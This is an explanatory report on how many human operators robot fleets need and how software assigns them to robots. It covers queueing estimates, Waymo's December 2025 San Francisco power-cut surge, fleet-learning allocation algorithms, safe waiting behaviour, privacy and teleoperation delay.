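Large pools of operators are more efficient than small ones. If ten buildings with 100 robots each had their own operators, they would need 40 in total for a mean wait of 38 seconds. If the buildings shared one pool, 28 operators would be enough for a mean wait of about 27 seconds, because a busy spell in one building would often coincide with a quiet one in another.

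### When many robots call at once

The assumption most likely to cause serious trouble is that robots call for help independently of one another. Robots in a fleet run the same policy and often share a building and a network, so one event can make many of them call at once.

Suppose a policy update makes each robot call every hour instead of every two hours. The load doubles to 5. Four operators can finish at most 80 calls an hour but receive 100, so the queue grows by about 20 calls an hour. Five operators could keep up only if they were never idle, but calls arrive irregularly, so they would sometimes be idle and couldn't make up the lost time. Six operators could keep up, with a mean wait of about 1.8 minutes.

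In practice, the queue for four operators would stop growing once enough robots were stuck. In a fleet of 100, it would level off with about 80 robots running, four getting help and 16 waiting about 12 minutes each.

A fire alarm could be worse because the calls would arrive in the same minute. If 60 robots call together and each call takes 3 minutes, four operators need 15 rounds to answer them all. The average robot waits 21 minutes and the last four wait 42, even if no other robot calls in the meantime. Answering all 60 within a minute would take nearly 60 operators, and the company would hardly ever need that many otherwise.

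Robots cannot call an operator during a network failure, and when the connection returns, all those that got stuck in the meantime may call at once.

A shared pool of operators helps with an alarm in one building, because operators who usually serve the other buildings can take some of the calls. If a bad update reaches every building on the same night, the pool doesn't help, so the company needs to be able to notice the problem quickly and withdraw the update.

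A simple alarm on the number of calls can help. The fleet in the example normally makes about eight calls in ten minutes, and would make 20 or more by chance in only about one ten-minute period every two weeks. An alarm set at 20 calls would go off immediately if 60 came in at once. If the call rate doubled, the alarm would go off in about a quarter of ten-minute periods, so the company might not notice for half an hour or more.

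### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its robotaxis spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for the answer. For the first few hours this worked without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above their usual volume, and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

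According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Engineers probably thought each check would take little operator time on its own, but a power cut can lead hundreds of cars to request checks at the same time.

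During those 11 hours, the fleet logged 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted under the state's rules as needing outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. The figure counts stops, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) treats it as more than 1,500 robotaxis. Waymo says that traffic jams and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of slow answers at dark signals. The company has not published how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, so outsiders cannot calculate how many agents would have been enough.

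The city's emergency department also had trouble reaching Waymo. Its director told a hearing in March 2026 that the department had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one staff member had spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo attributed the hotline delays to the same surge in requests. A company that plans staff only for calls from robots may therefore have too few when people also call during a surge. From July 2026, a California law requires that first responders be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds, KQED reports.

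The cars were a danger while they waited because some had stopped where they blocked the way for emergency services.

Most of Waymo's fixes reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, and that one decision gives every car there the context it lacked and makes it less likely to ask. A building operator could do the same by telling the whole fleet that a fire alarm is only a test. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At the hearing, its representatives said the company had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but they could not say how many people it had hired for this.

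### What companies disclose

Waymo has published the clearest ratio of vehicles to remote agents. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

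The count includes the US team that deals with collisions and the police, but leaves out some of the people who keep the cars running, such as roadside crews. The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, and some are always charging or parked, so each agent serves fewer than 43 moving cars.

Waymo's figure of 70 is the number of agents on duty at one time, although KQED's report suggests it is the number employed. Keeping one desk occupied day and night takes 168 hours of work a week. At May Mobility, another self-driving company, an agent's shift includes 6 hours and 55 minutes of work after breaks. If each agent worked five such shifts a week, 70 desks would need about 340 people, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. In the example of 100 robots, keeping four operators on duty round the clock would mean employing about 20. The company could truthfully advertise 25 robots per operator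 on duty, even though it would employ one operator for every five robots.

Other companies disclose less. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey where its remote specialists are based and that they work 12-hour shifts, but not how many there are. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Tesla also gave no headcount in their letters, which were published with Aurora's. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), all seven companies he asked, including Waymo, refused to say how often their staff intervene.

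A staffing ratio shows little about how independent the vehicles are unless we also know how often they request help. If a typical request took 20 seconds, 70 agents working nonstop could answer one request from each of 3,000 cars about every 14 minutes. The same 70 agents would also be enough if each car requested help once a day, though most would be idle. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure of its driving system, because the cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent answers. That is a fair point about the driving system, but anyone checking whether 70 agents are enough would still need to know how many requests they handle and how many of those leave a car waiting.

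Hoque and colleagues give no ratios for the warehouse companies they list. For delivery robots, the nearest figure in the research is one person to twelve robots, from *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019). Its motivating example is a delivery fleet, but the twelve robots were characters in a simulation based on a video game. The twelve participants, each managing twelve robots, did significantly better when software chose which robot to control next.

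Experiments with real robot arms have used far more people per robot than Waymo does. Hoque and colleagues used two people for four arms, and tests of HELP, a system for training a fleet on its own runs, used two people for twelve robots. The researchers were studying how robots learn, so these ratios don't show how few people would be enough.

### Why a robotaxi ratio does not fit a robot arm

Waymo's agents give remote guidance, which usually takes seconds, and are then free to help another car. Teleoperating an arm to free a trapped hose may take several minutes. If each call took 20 seconds, 70 operators working without a pause could help each of 3,000 robots once every 14 minutes. With 3-minute calls, they could help each robot only once every 129 minutes.

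A car that asks for advice also keeps control of its driving and can often solve the problem while it waits, leaving the remote agent with nothing to do. A home robot that has never learned to make a bed, however, is unlikely to work out how in the next minute.

Waymo says its cars can also reject unsafe advice, but that protection has limits. According to the senator's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. A teleoperated arm, by contrast, depends on the operator for every movement, so a tired or hurried operator has more ways to break something.

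Even the car companies rarely use direct control. Tesla lets its operators drive a car only as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but in February the company said it had never used the tool outside training.

Distance also matters more for teleoperation than for giving guidance. The median delay between a Waymo car and an agent is about 150 milliseconds each way if the agent is in the United States and 250 if the agent is abroad. An agent abroad would see the result of a command about half a second after giving it. That delay hardly affects someone choosing a route, but it could make steering a gripper towards a glass difficult. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A company that teleoperates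 arms may therefore have to keep its operators closer to the robots, which would mean splitting them into smaller pools and employing more of them in total to keep waiting times the same.

Floor workers need a separate calculation because they cannot serve distant buildings. Suppose each of 100 robots needs a hard reset every 25 hours, and each reset takes 15 minutes including the walk. That is four resets an hour, which would take up all of one worker's time, so a single worker would fall further behind. With two workers, the mean wait would be about 5 minutes. Ten such buildings would need 20 floor workers on every shift, even if one remote pool answered the calls from all ten.

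## Assign operators when several robots need help

The staffing estimates treat all calls alike, but some matter much more than others. When more robots need help than there are free operators, the company has to decide which robots to help first. A robot stuck across a fire exit should get help before three robots that are unsure how to fold a towel. An operator with 20 calls on the screen may take too long to work out which are most urgent, so researchers have designed software to choose.

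### The Interactive Fleet Learning problem

Hoque and colleagues named this problem Interactive Fleet Learning. A fleet of *N* robots shares one policy and can call on *M* operators, where *M* is much smaller than *N*. At each timestep, the software fills in a table with a row for each robot and a column for each operator. An entry is 1 if that operator is helping that robot and 0 otherwise. Each row and column has at most one 1, because a robot can get help from only one operator at a time and an operator can help only one robot.

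The software fills in the table using the state of every robot, the current policy, the previous assignments, and the type and length of each intervention under way. It needs to track interventions because it should not send an operator elsewhere halfway through a hard reset.

In Interactive Fleet Learning, unlike in an ordinary queue, the order in which operators help robots affects how well the robots later work alone. Whenever an operator steers a robot, the software adds the robot's state and the operator's action to the training data and updates the shared policy, so steering may teach the whole fleet to fall less often. A hard reset, such as lifting a fallen robot, gets that robot working again but adds no training data.

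### How Fleet-DAgger assigns operators

Fleet-DAgger is a family of algorithms that give each robot a priority score of zero or more. At each timestep, the software does the following:

1. It scores all the robots and sorts them by score.
2. It leaves anyone who is doing a hard reset in place until the reset is finished.
3. It leaves an operator who is steering a robot in place for at least *t_T* timesteps, to prevent rapid switching.
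4. Once that minimum has passed, it keeps the operator there only if the robot still has high priority.
5. It sends each free operator to the highest-scoring robot that has no help.
6. It sends nobody to a robot with a score of zero, even if an operator is free.

The algorithms differ in how they calculate the score. The one that Hoque and colleagues propose is called C.U.R., for constraint, uncertainty and risk. It ranks robots in this order:

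- robots in a fault state;
- robots whose novelty is above a threshold;
- robots whose estimated probability of entering a fault state is above a threshold, so that an operator can steer them clear before they need a hard reset.

"Risk" in C.U.R. therefore means the risk of needing a hard reset, which is different from both task risk and the risk of injury.

Suppose two operators are free and three walking robots need help. One has fallen over, one is in an unfamiliar room, and one is in a familiar room but has a 90% chance of falling. C.U.R. assigns the operators to the first two. If the third robot then falls, it moves to the top of the list, but someone has to lift it. This order makes much less sense when a floor worker needs five minutes to reach the robot than when a reset is quick.

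At the start of training, C.U.R. instead gives failed robots zero priority for a set period, leaving them idle while the operators steer the others. The untrained policy would probably fail again soon after a reset, so the operators are more useful producing training data. In the simulated tasks, this period lasted 250, 1,000 or 2,500 timesteps out of 10,000.

At one second per timestep, 2,500 timesteps is about 42 minutes. A failed robot can safely lie on the floor that long in a simulation, but in a real corridor it could trip people or block their way out. A company should copy this step only in a closed training area, or after a floor worker has moved the failed robots out of the way.

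### Tests with simulated robots and real arms

Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots with 10 supervisors. The supervisors were programs already trained to do the tasks, not people. The three tasks were walking with a humanoid, walking with a four-legged robot, and manipulating a cube with a four-fingered hand. A robot needed a hard reset if it fell over or dropped the cube, and each reset took five timesteps.

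The researchers compared C.U.R. with random assignment that used about the same total supervisor time, and with an algorithm that ranked robots by novelty before attending to failed ones. In the hand task, they also tested a ranking that combined novelty with task risk. In a final comparison, supervisors only did hard resets and never steered.

C.U.R. completed the most tasks in all three environments. Its return on human effort, a measure of output per unit of human time, was up to 8.8 times that of the other methods. It also needed fewer hard resets in the walking tasks, but in the hand task hard resets rose and its lead in return on human effort was smaller. The researchers suspect that the hand task was too hard for the policy to learn in the time available, so a hand usually dropped the cube again after a reset.

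They then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 timesteps with supervisors doing only hard resets. The table shows the results for the hand.

| How supervisors were assigned during training | Successes | Hard resets | Hard resets per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C.U.R. | 6,033 | 2,344 | 39 |
| At random | 7,360 | 2,954 | 40 |
| Novelty and task risk first | 4,296 | 1,398 | 33 |
| Novelty first | 3,032 | 1,765 | 58 |
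| Hard resets only | 70 | 523 | 747 |

For the hand, random assignment produced the policy with the most successes, even though another method made the best use of supervisors during training. All five policies were far behind the supervisor program, which had 21,609 successes and 1,202 hard resets. C.U.R. did better with the humanoid, which completed 771 successful walks, compared with 746 after random assignment and 618 after ranking by novelty. For the four-legged robot, C.U.R. and the novelty ranking tied at 257 successes, but C.U.R. needed 64 hard resets and the novelty ranking needed 109.

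The number of supervisors mattered too. With one supervisor for 100 robots, walking robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them. Ten supervisors gave the highest return on human effort. The robots completed more walks with 25 supervisors than with ten, but 50 made almost no further difference.

In the physical test, two people helped four robot arms push cubes towards target positions. The arms belonged to two ABB YuMi robots in laboratories about half a mile apart. According to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), the operators worked from a third location. They saw each workspace from above and used a keyboard to choose one of four pushes. An arm needed a hard reset if its cube hit the edge or went out of reach.

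C.U.R. again had the highest return on human effort, the most successes, the fewest hard resets and the least idle time, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the risk of a fault is harder to estimate from camera images. They also point out that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which makes the policies disagree when no help is needed. The experiment had three runs of 250 timesteps for each method, with the researchers as operators, so it is weak evidence of how much C.U.R. would help a company.

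### Assumptions that fail in a building

Hoque and colleagues list several simplifying assumptions, and a building with people in it breaks most of them.

The model treats operators as understanding every scene perfectly and moving between robots without delay. A supervisor can leave a robot after five timesteps in the simulations. If a real operator takes eight seconds to understand the scene and then steers for five seconds, getting oriented takes up more than 60% of the call. In that case, the software should keep operators with each robot for longer.

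One operator may be good at freeing a trapped hose and poor at folding sheets. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) proposes sending each failure to the operator most competent to handle it, and *IIFL* (2023) lets the fleet learn from operators who do the same task differently.

Even when two robots need hard resets of equal length, a floor worker takes longer to reach one on the fifth floor than one next door, so the order of visits matters. *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, by Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, studies which robots a single person should assist when several need help. Hoque and colleagues describe that paper's approach as finding a route through a network of robots that need physical assistance.

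Robots in a fleet may not be independent or have the same abilities. When two meet in a narrow corridor, for example, backing one out may free the other. A fleet may also include a wheeled robot and a humanoid, which have different states and actions.

*Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025) presents software that accounts for unreliable connections when it assigns operators, rather than assuming a perfect network. The software also tries to avoid collecting the same correction repeatedly. In simulations with 100 robots and four environments, its return on human effort was up to 3.37 times that of earlier methods. The UT Austin Swarm Lab (2024) reports that it helped most where connections were unstable.

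Avoiding repeated corrections is good for training but can leave robots stuck. If 40 robots call about the same unfamiliar cupboard handle, the first few corrections may provide most of the useful training data, but the other robots still need help until the company has trained and installed the new policy.

### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues define return on human effort (ROHE) as the expected value of

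(*M* / *N*) × *R* / (1 + *H*)

Here *R* is the total reward, which in the experiments is 1 for each completed task. *H* is the number of operator steps, where one step is one operator helping one robot for one timestep. The added 1 avoids dividing by zero when nobody helps.

Consider two fleets that each have 100 robots and 10 operators, so *M*/*N* is 0.1. Fleet A completes 1,000 tasks with 500 operator steps, and fleet B completes 1,100 tasks with 800 steps. Their scores are:

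- A: 0.1 × 1,000 / 501 ≈ 0.20
- B: 0.1 × 1,100 / 801 ≈ 0.14

A ranks higher, but a company might prefer B, which completed 100 more tasks with 300 more operator steps. If a completed task earns $5 and an operator step costs 50 cents, A makes $4,750 after paying for help and B makes $5,100. B makes more whenever a completed task earns more than three operator steps cost.

Two other cases give odd results. A fleet that got no help and completed only ten tasks would score 1.0, five times A's score. And if A's company hired ten more operators who never did anything, *M*/*N* and the score would both double. ROHE is therefore most useful alongside the number of tasks completed, for comparing ways of assigning the same operators to the same fleet.

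A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't count injuries unless the reward includes them. If fleet A had injured two people and fleet B nobody, A would still score 0.20 and rank higher. If the company subtracted a penalty from the reward for each injury, B would rank higher when each penalty outweighed about 156 completed tasks, but A could still make up for its injuries by completing more tasks.

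A very large penalty creates a different error. With a penalty of 1,000 tasks per injury, A's total reward would be −1,000 and its score about −0.20. If its operators then wasted another 500 steps, the score would rise to −0.10, because the formula would divide the same negative total by a larger number. It is safer to reject any assignment method that breaks a fixed limit on harm and to use ROHE only to compare the rest. Hoque and colleagues mention that designers of a safety-critical system might instead minimise constraint violations, but the violations in their experiments are falls, dropped cubes and misplaced blocks, not injuries.

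### Serving the most dangerous situations first

C.U.R. has no category for danger to people. A company could add one, ranked above all the others, for dangers that build slowly, such as a robot blocking an escape route or stopped on a staircase. The company should place a robot in this category based on where it is and what it is doing, not on a learned estimate of injury risk.

This rule delays other calls only slightly if dangerous calls are rare. In the staffing example, 100 robots make 50 calls an hour, each lasting 3 minutes. Suppose that 5 of the 50 are dangerous and that operators finish their current call before taking the next. The table shows mean waits from a standard priority-queue calculation.

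| Operators | All calls, in order of arrival | Dangerous calls, if served first | Other calls, if dangerous ones go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 minutes | 46 seconds | 4.6 minutes |
| 4 | 38 seconds | 15 seconds | 41 seconds |

The average wait over all calls stays the same because the operators do the same amount of work in a different order. Throughput hardly changes unless the robots that now wait longer are more productive than the ones helped first.

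The benefit shrinks if the company marks too many calls as dangerous. If half the calls had priority, three operators would reach them in an average of 72 seconds, and the remaining calls would wait about 7 minutes.

Even 46 seconds may be too long for a robot blocking an exit during a fire. If three operators could interrupt ordinary calls, only about one dangerous call in 450 would have to wait. Fleet-DAgger's minimum intervention time would prevent such interruptions, so the company would need to make an exception for dangerous calls. The robot that loses its operator must also be able to stop safely, so the company could not interrupt an operator who is moving a glass through the air.

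The fleet loses much more during a surge, when operators are never free. Suppose four dangerous calls an hour reach one operator, and each takes 6 minutes because the operator has to watch until the area is clear. That leaves 36 minutes for ordinary 3-minute calls, enough for 12 instead of 20. If each ordinary call leads to one completed task and one useful correction, the fleet loses eight tasks and eight corrections an hour, or 40% of each.

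The dangerous calls may contribute little new training data. Guiding a robot away from an exit could involve a movement it already knows, while an unfamiliar cupboard handle would teach it something new. The policy would then improve more slowly, and the fleet would make more calls for longer. Unless the reward accounted for harm, ROHE would also fall, even though the building had become safer.

### Learning from an operator's own choices

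*Scaled Autonomy* avoids writing a priority rule by copying the choices of an experienced operator. Swamy and colleagues first have the operator manage four robots, few enough to watch at once, and record which one the operator chooses to control at each timestep. A neural network learns a score *φ* for each robot's state, on the assumption that the operator chooses robot *i* with probability

*e*^*φ*(*s_i*) / Σ_*j* *e*^*φ*(*s_j*)

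If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator would choose the first 61% of the time, the second 22%, and each of the others 8%. With a larger fleet, the software scores every robot and switches the operator to the one with the highest score.

The formula compares robots with each other because an operator can choose only one at a time. If two robots are about to hit a wall and the operator takes the first, the second still needs help. A simple classifier that treats every unchosen robot as an example of "no help needed" would wrongly learn that the second didn't. In a simulation with 12 robots, the comparative model picked the same robot as a simulated operator's true scoring rule 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the classifier.

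In the 12-person video-game study, where the software's choices worked better than the participants' own, the software switched each participant to the highest-scoring robot every 15 timesteps. In a pilot study, participants were confused when the software only highlighted the suggested robot.

Participants also rated their success higher with the software, at 3.9 out of 7 compared with 2.3 without it, but the difference was no longer significant once they had seen their actual scores. The corrections they gave with the software's help did not produce a significantly better robot policy either, so the study supports using the method to get more work done but not to speed up training.

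In a small hardware demonstration, one of the researchers drove as many as three wheeled robots around a track. The software had learned to give high scores to robots near obstacles or stuck in corners, and the robots again did better when the software chose which one the researcher should help.

The method can at best match the operator it copies. One participant's model gave priority to robots near the goal and another's to robots near health packs, because each participant's robots tended to fail there. If an operator ignored robots parked across exits, the software would learn to ignore them too. The method also assumes that people would use the same priorities with 12 robots as with four.

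### Restless bandits for robots that are not learning

If the policy is fixed, the company can ask how much an operator's help would save now and later, without considering what the robots might learn. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of which robots to help as a restless bandit problem. The "bandits" are slot machines, and a gambler has to choose which ones to play. They are "restless" because they keep changing even when nobody plays them, just as robots carry on or get stuck while the operators are busy elsewhere.

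Each robot in the model has a series of tasks, such as reaching the next waypoint, and is in either a normal or a fault state. A robot in a fault state stays there until an operator helps. The software is given the cost of each step and the probability that the robot will finish its task or get stuck at that step, with and without an operator.

Finding the best assignment for the whole fleet quickly becomes impossible as the number of robots grows. A robot with seven tasks has 15 possible states, so 25 such robots have 15²⁵ (about 2.5 × 10²⁹) possible combinations of states.

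The researchers instead use a number called the Whittle index, which the software can compute for each robot separately. If a robot were charged a fee for each step of help, its index would be the fee at which getting help and carrying on alone are equally good. At each step, the operators help the robots with the highest positive indices.

Suppose a robot stuck in a pothole has an index of 12, one approaching a crowded crossing has 5, and one on an empty pavement has −1. Two operators would help the first two robots. A third operator would stay free, because the drawbacks of helping the last robot would outweigh the benefits.

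The method works only if raising the fee never makes help worthwhile in a state where it wasn't before. This condition held in 940 to 999 of 1,000 randomly generated cases, depending on the model's weight on future costs.

Dahiya and colleagues tested the index on simulated delivery robots in a city. With up to four robots and two operators, they could compute the best possible assignment, and the index method's cost stayed within 1.13 times that optimum. In fleets of up to 25 robots, it had lower costs than three simpler methods:

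- helping the robots with the largest immediate benefit from an operator;
- looking one or two steps ahead across the whole fleet;
- helping only robots that were already stuck.

The last of these did worst, which supports sending operators to some robots before they fail. The index method was also much faster than looking two steps ahead. With nine robots and three operators, it took about two millionths of a second per decision once the software had calculated the indices, compared with 62 seconds for looking two steps ahead.

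A company would have to estimate all those probabilities from its records, and again after each policy update. The penalties in the tests mainly represented time to reach the destination, so the method would have the same limitation as ROHE. The company could increase the penalty for each step a robot spends blocking an exit, but it would still be trading danger against delay.

### Urgency scores from a language model

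FleetAgent, Peng and colleagues' system for self-driving cars, includes safety in its priority score. A language model reads a compact description of the road, nearby vehicles and the car's planned path, then rates how urgently the car needs an operator. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is an immediate safety problem.

The researchers created examples of bad plans by replacing the human driver's path in recorded scenes with one from a different kind of manoeuvre, such as accelerating instead of holding a steady speed. Another language model drafted an explanation and score for each example, and people checked them.

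The main measure is the intervention failure rate. A score counts as a failure if it is below the human-checked score or more than 2 points above it. FleetAgent failed on 12.12% of the test examples. The language model it builds on, given a text description of the same scenes, failed on 15.14%.

The improvement may be less useful than it appears. Of the 1,982 test examples, 1,693 used the human driver's own path. If all of those had human-checked scores between 0 and 2, a program that gave every car a 2 would fail on at most 14.6% of examples. The measure also combines missed emergencies with false alarms, so it doesn't show how often FleetAgent missed a dangerous plan.

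Peng and colleagues tested FleetAgent only on recorded data, with no operators using the scores. At 4.4 seconds per response, one processor handling robots one at a time would take more than seven minutes to score a fleet of 100. Batch processing or more hardware would shorten that. A company could use such scores to sort calls that are already waiting, but a stairwell or a blocked exit should still put a robot at the top of the list, regardless of its score.

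### Diffusion policies

The physical test of C.U.R. showed the same averaging problem as the example of the chair with a route on either side. Robohub suggested using diffusion policies to fix it. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes the noise in steps until an action remains, so it can learn to go left or right without averaging the two.

These policies also provide a different measure of uncertainty, the diffusion loss. During training, the software adds noise to a demonstrated action, and a network learns to predict that noise. The diffusion loss is the size of the network's error. When the robot is working, the software can compute the same loss for an action the policy proposes. A large loss suggests that the action is unlike those demonstrated in similar situations. If people demonstrated both going left and going right, both actions can have a small loss.

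*Diff-DAgger* (2024) used a diffusion policy to decide when a single robot should call for help. *Diffusion Policy for Interactive Fleet Learning with Scalable Human Supervision* (Shen, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Virginia, extended the idea to fleets, using diffusion loss both to trigger calls and to rank them. On the same simulated hand task, the diffusion policy succeeded more often than the simpler network used in earlier fleet experiments. Adjusting the calling threshold based on the outcomes of earlier runs also helped the software account for the limited number of operators. Because the policy and the ranking signal changed together, the higher success rate may come from a better policy rather than from better assignment of operators.

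## Keep the robot safe while it waits, then hand over control

After the software assigns an operator to a robot, that person still has to connect, understand the scene and take control. The robot must stay harmless until then and be ready to resume work afterwards.

### One call from start to finish

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports how experts describe a remote intervention on a self-driving car. The operator receives a notification, assesses the situation, drives past the problem, guides the car into a safe state and prompts it to resume driving itself.

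The table applies a similar sequence to the cleaning robot whose vacuum hose has caught on a chair leg.

| Stage | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects that it is stuck | 12 s | The no-progress timer |
| It lets go of the hose and takes up a safe hold | 5 s | Assumption |
| It waits for a free operator | 38 s | Mean wait with four operators for 100 robots |
| The first images arrive | 1 s | Slowest result on a public 5G network |
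| The operator works out what has happened | 8 s | Assumption |
| The operator frees the hose | 60 s | Assumption |
| The operator checks the robot and hands back control | 10 s | Assumption |

The call takes 134 seconds, and the operator steers for only 60 of them. For 64 seconds before that, nobody is helping, and the safety of people nearby depends on the robot's onboard safety functions and on where and how it waits. Some robots wait much longer than average, so the hold needs to stay safe for more than a minute.

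### Choosing a safe hold

A useful test is whether the robot could stay in the same place and posture, holding the same object, for an hour without endangering anyone. If so, it should stop there and call. If not, it should call while moving somewhere safer.

Engineers can prepare for this by marking on the building map where the robot must not stop, such as stairs and exits, and where it may park. Before the robot enters a no-stopping area, it should check that it has room to leave on the far side and a clear way back. If it gets into trouble there, retracing its last few steps is often the best option, because that route was clear a moment ago. A simple, well-tested controller should make this move, since the learned policy may have caused the trouble.

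The robot's posture while it waits also matters. A wheeled robot can apply its brakes, but a humanoid uses battery power to stay standing and can trip people if it lies down. The humanoid could stand in a marked bay for a short wait and lie down there for a long one.

Stopping on the spot would be wrong in all three of the following cases.

| Where the trouble starts | Safe hold | If nobody answers or the link drops | If the robot cannot reach the hold |
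|---|---|---|---|
| In a lift doorway | Back out and stand beside the lift, clear of the doors | Cancel the trip and stay on the landing | Sound an alert and call a floor worker to pull it out |
| On an escape route | Move to a marked bay or room off the route | Stay in the bay, even if a fire alarm sounds | Move as close to the wall as possible and call a floor worker at once |
| With a hot pan in the gripper | Put the pan on a heatproof surface, let go and step back | Leave the pan there and warn people aloud | Hold the pan still and low over the worktop, and ask an adult nearby for help |

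A robot in a lift doorway stops the doors from closing, which can trap people on other floors who depend on the lift. If the robot is inside the lift when something goes wrong, it should ride to a floor where it can get out.

A robot on an escape route should start moving before an operator answers. A floor worker should also be able to release its brakes by hand, because a heavy robot with locked wheels is hard to drag away during a fire.

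The limits on unsupervised actions would normally stop a home robot from carrying a hot pan near people, but it might pick one up without detecting the heat. Opening the gripper would then be dangerous, so losing the link must not trigger a release. A gripper that locks when the power fails keeps hold of the pan but could also trap someone's finger, so floor workers and residents need a way to open it by hand.

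### When nobody answers or the link drops

If no operator answers, a robot should escalate the call rather than keep repeating it. A company might have the robot raise the call's priority after 30 seconds, alert a second pool of operators after two minutes, and then contact a floor worker or the adult in the home. After ten minutes, it could abandon the chore and move to a place where it can wait until the next day. These times are examples. A blocked exit would justify calling on-site help immediately.

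To get help without a connection, the robot needs a loudspeaker, a light and a control that lets someone nearby move it. It should also keep enough battery power to reach its long-term hold.

A lost connection during teleoperation is more urgent because the arm may be moving. If the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s and repeats the last command for 0.3 seconds after the link fails, it travels another 15 cm, enough to knock a glass off a shelf. The robot should slow down as soon as commands stop arriving on schedule, and it should reject any that arrive late. After reconnecting, the operator should have to look at the scene and take control again.

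The exception is a humanoid on a staircase, which has to keep going until it is off the stairs.

### Privacy and security before the link opens

An operator can see a great deal in a home. Tau's robots have two cameras and record video that the company uses to train its software. Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist, told CBS News that the cameras could capture receipts and bills. Koch, Tau's chief executive, replied that the company has "full control" over its data because it built the cameras, networking and computers itself. His reply doesn't show who can watch the recordings or how long Tau keeps them.

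1X's operators can see and hear through NEO. BGR reports that owners can end a session at any time and opt out of some data collection.

The owner's agreement does not cover a guest, a child's friend or a neighbour in the hallway, who may not know what the lights on NEO's head mean. The robot should announce that a person is about to watch through its cameras, and give people time to object or leave the room. If someone objects, it should block the operator's access to the cameras, go to a safe hold and postpone the chore. The company needs separate permission to keep the video for training, since someone who accepts help with a trapped hose hasn't necessarily agreed to that use.

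Software can limit what the operator sees and hears by turning off the microphone, sending a still image instead of live video, or blurring faces and documents. Blurring must leave people's outlines visible, because an operator who can't see a child could injure them with the robot.

The operator's link to the robot needs to be secure because an intruder could also use it to move the robot. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. The flaw let someone within radio range take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby.

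A company should encrypt the link, have the robot and the operator's computer verify each other, and end the operator's access when the call ends. No command sent over the link should be able to switch off the robot's collision protection. If the robot can't verify the operator's computer, it should act as though nobody had answered.

### How delay degrades teleoperation

During teleoperation, the operator sees where the robot was a moment ago. If a gripper moves at 20 cm/s and the picture is 0.3 seconds old, the gripper is 6 cm past where it appears to be. The operator stops too late, waits for the picture to catch up and then moves back.

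*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, breaks the delay into four parts:

*T_total* = *T_ctrl* + *T_proc* + max(*T_i*) + *T_video*

*T_ctrl* is the time to send the command, *T_proc* is the processing delay, *T_i* is the response time of body part *i*, and *T_video* is the time for the picture to return. Only the slowest body part that the task needs counts toward the total. If these delays are 30, 20, 150 and 100 milliseconds (ms) respectively, the total is 300 ms. Halving the 30 ms network delay would save only 15 ms, while replacing the 150 ms gripper with one that responds in 75 ms would save 75 ms, as long as no other part the task needs takes longer than 75 ms.

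Processing can also add more delay than the time it takes to compute. Some of the team's smoothing filters ran in under 0.01 ms but made the movement lag by more than 200 ms, because they smooth it partly by using older commands. So engineers need to measure the time from the operator's movement to the robot's.

The team had operators move a simulated gripper to a 2 cm target. This took about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 ms added and 62 seconds with 800 ms added. Once the total delay was below about 100 ms, reducing it further helped little. The test had only ten trials per condition, but the increases are large.

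The limit differs in other experiments. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people drove a simulated mobile robot with delays from 0 to 500 ms. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Brain recordings changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, which suggests that participants were already working harder at delays too short to make their driving noticeably worse.

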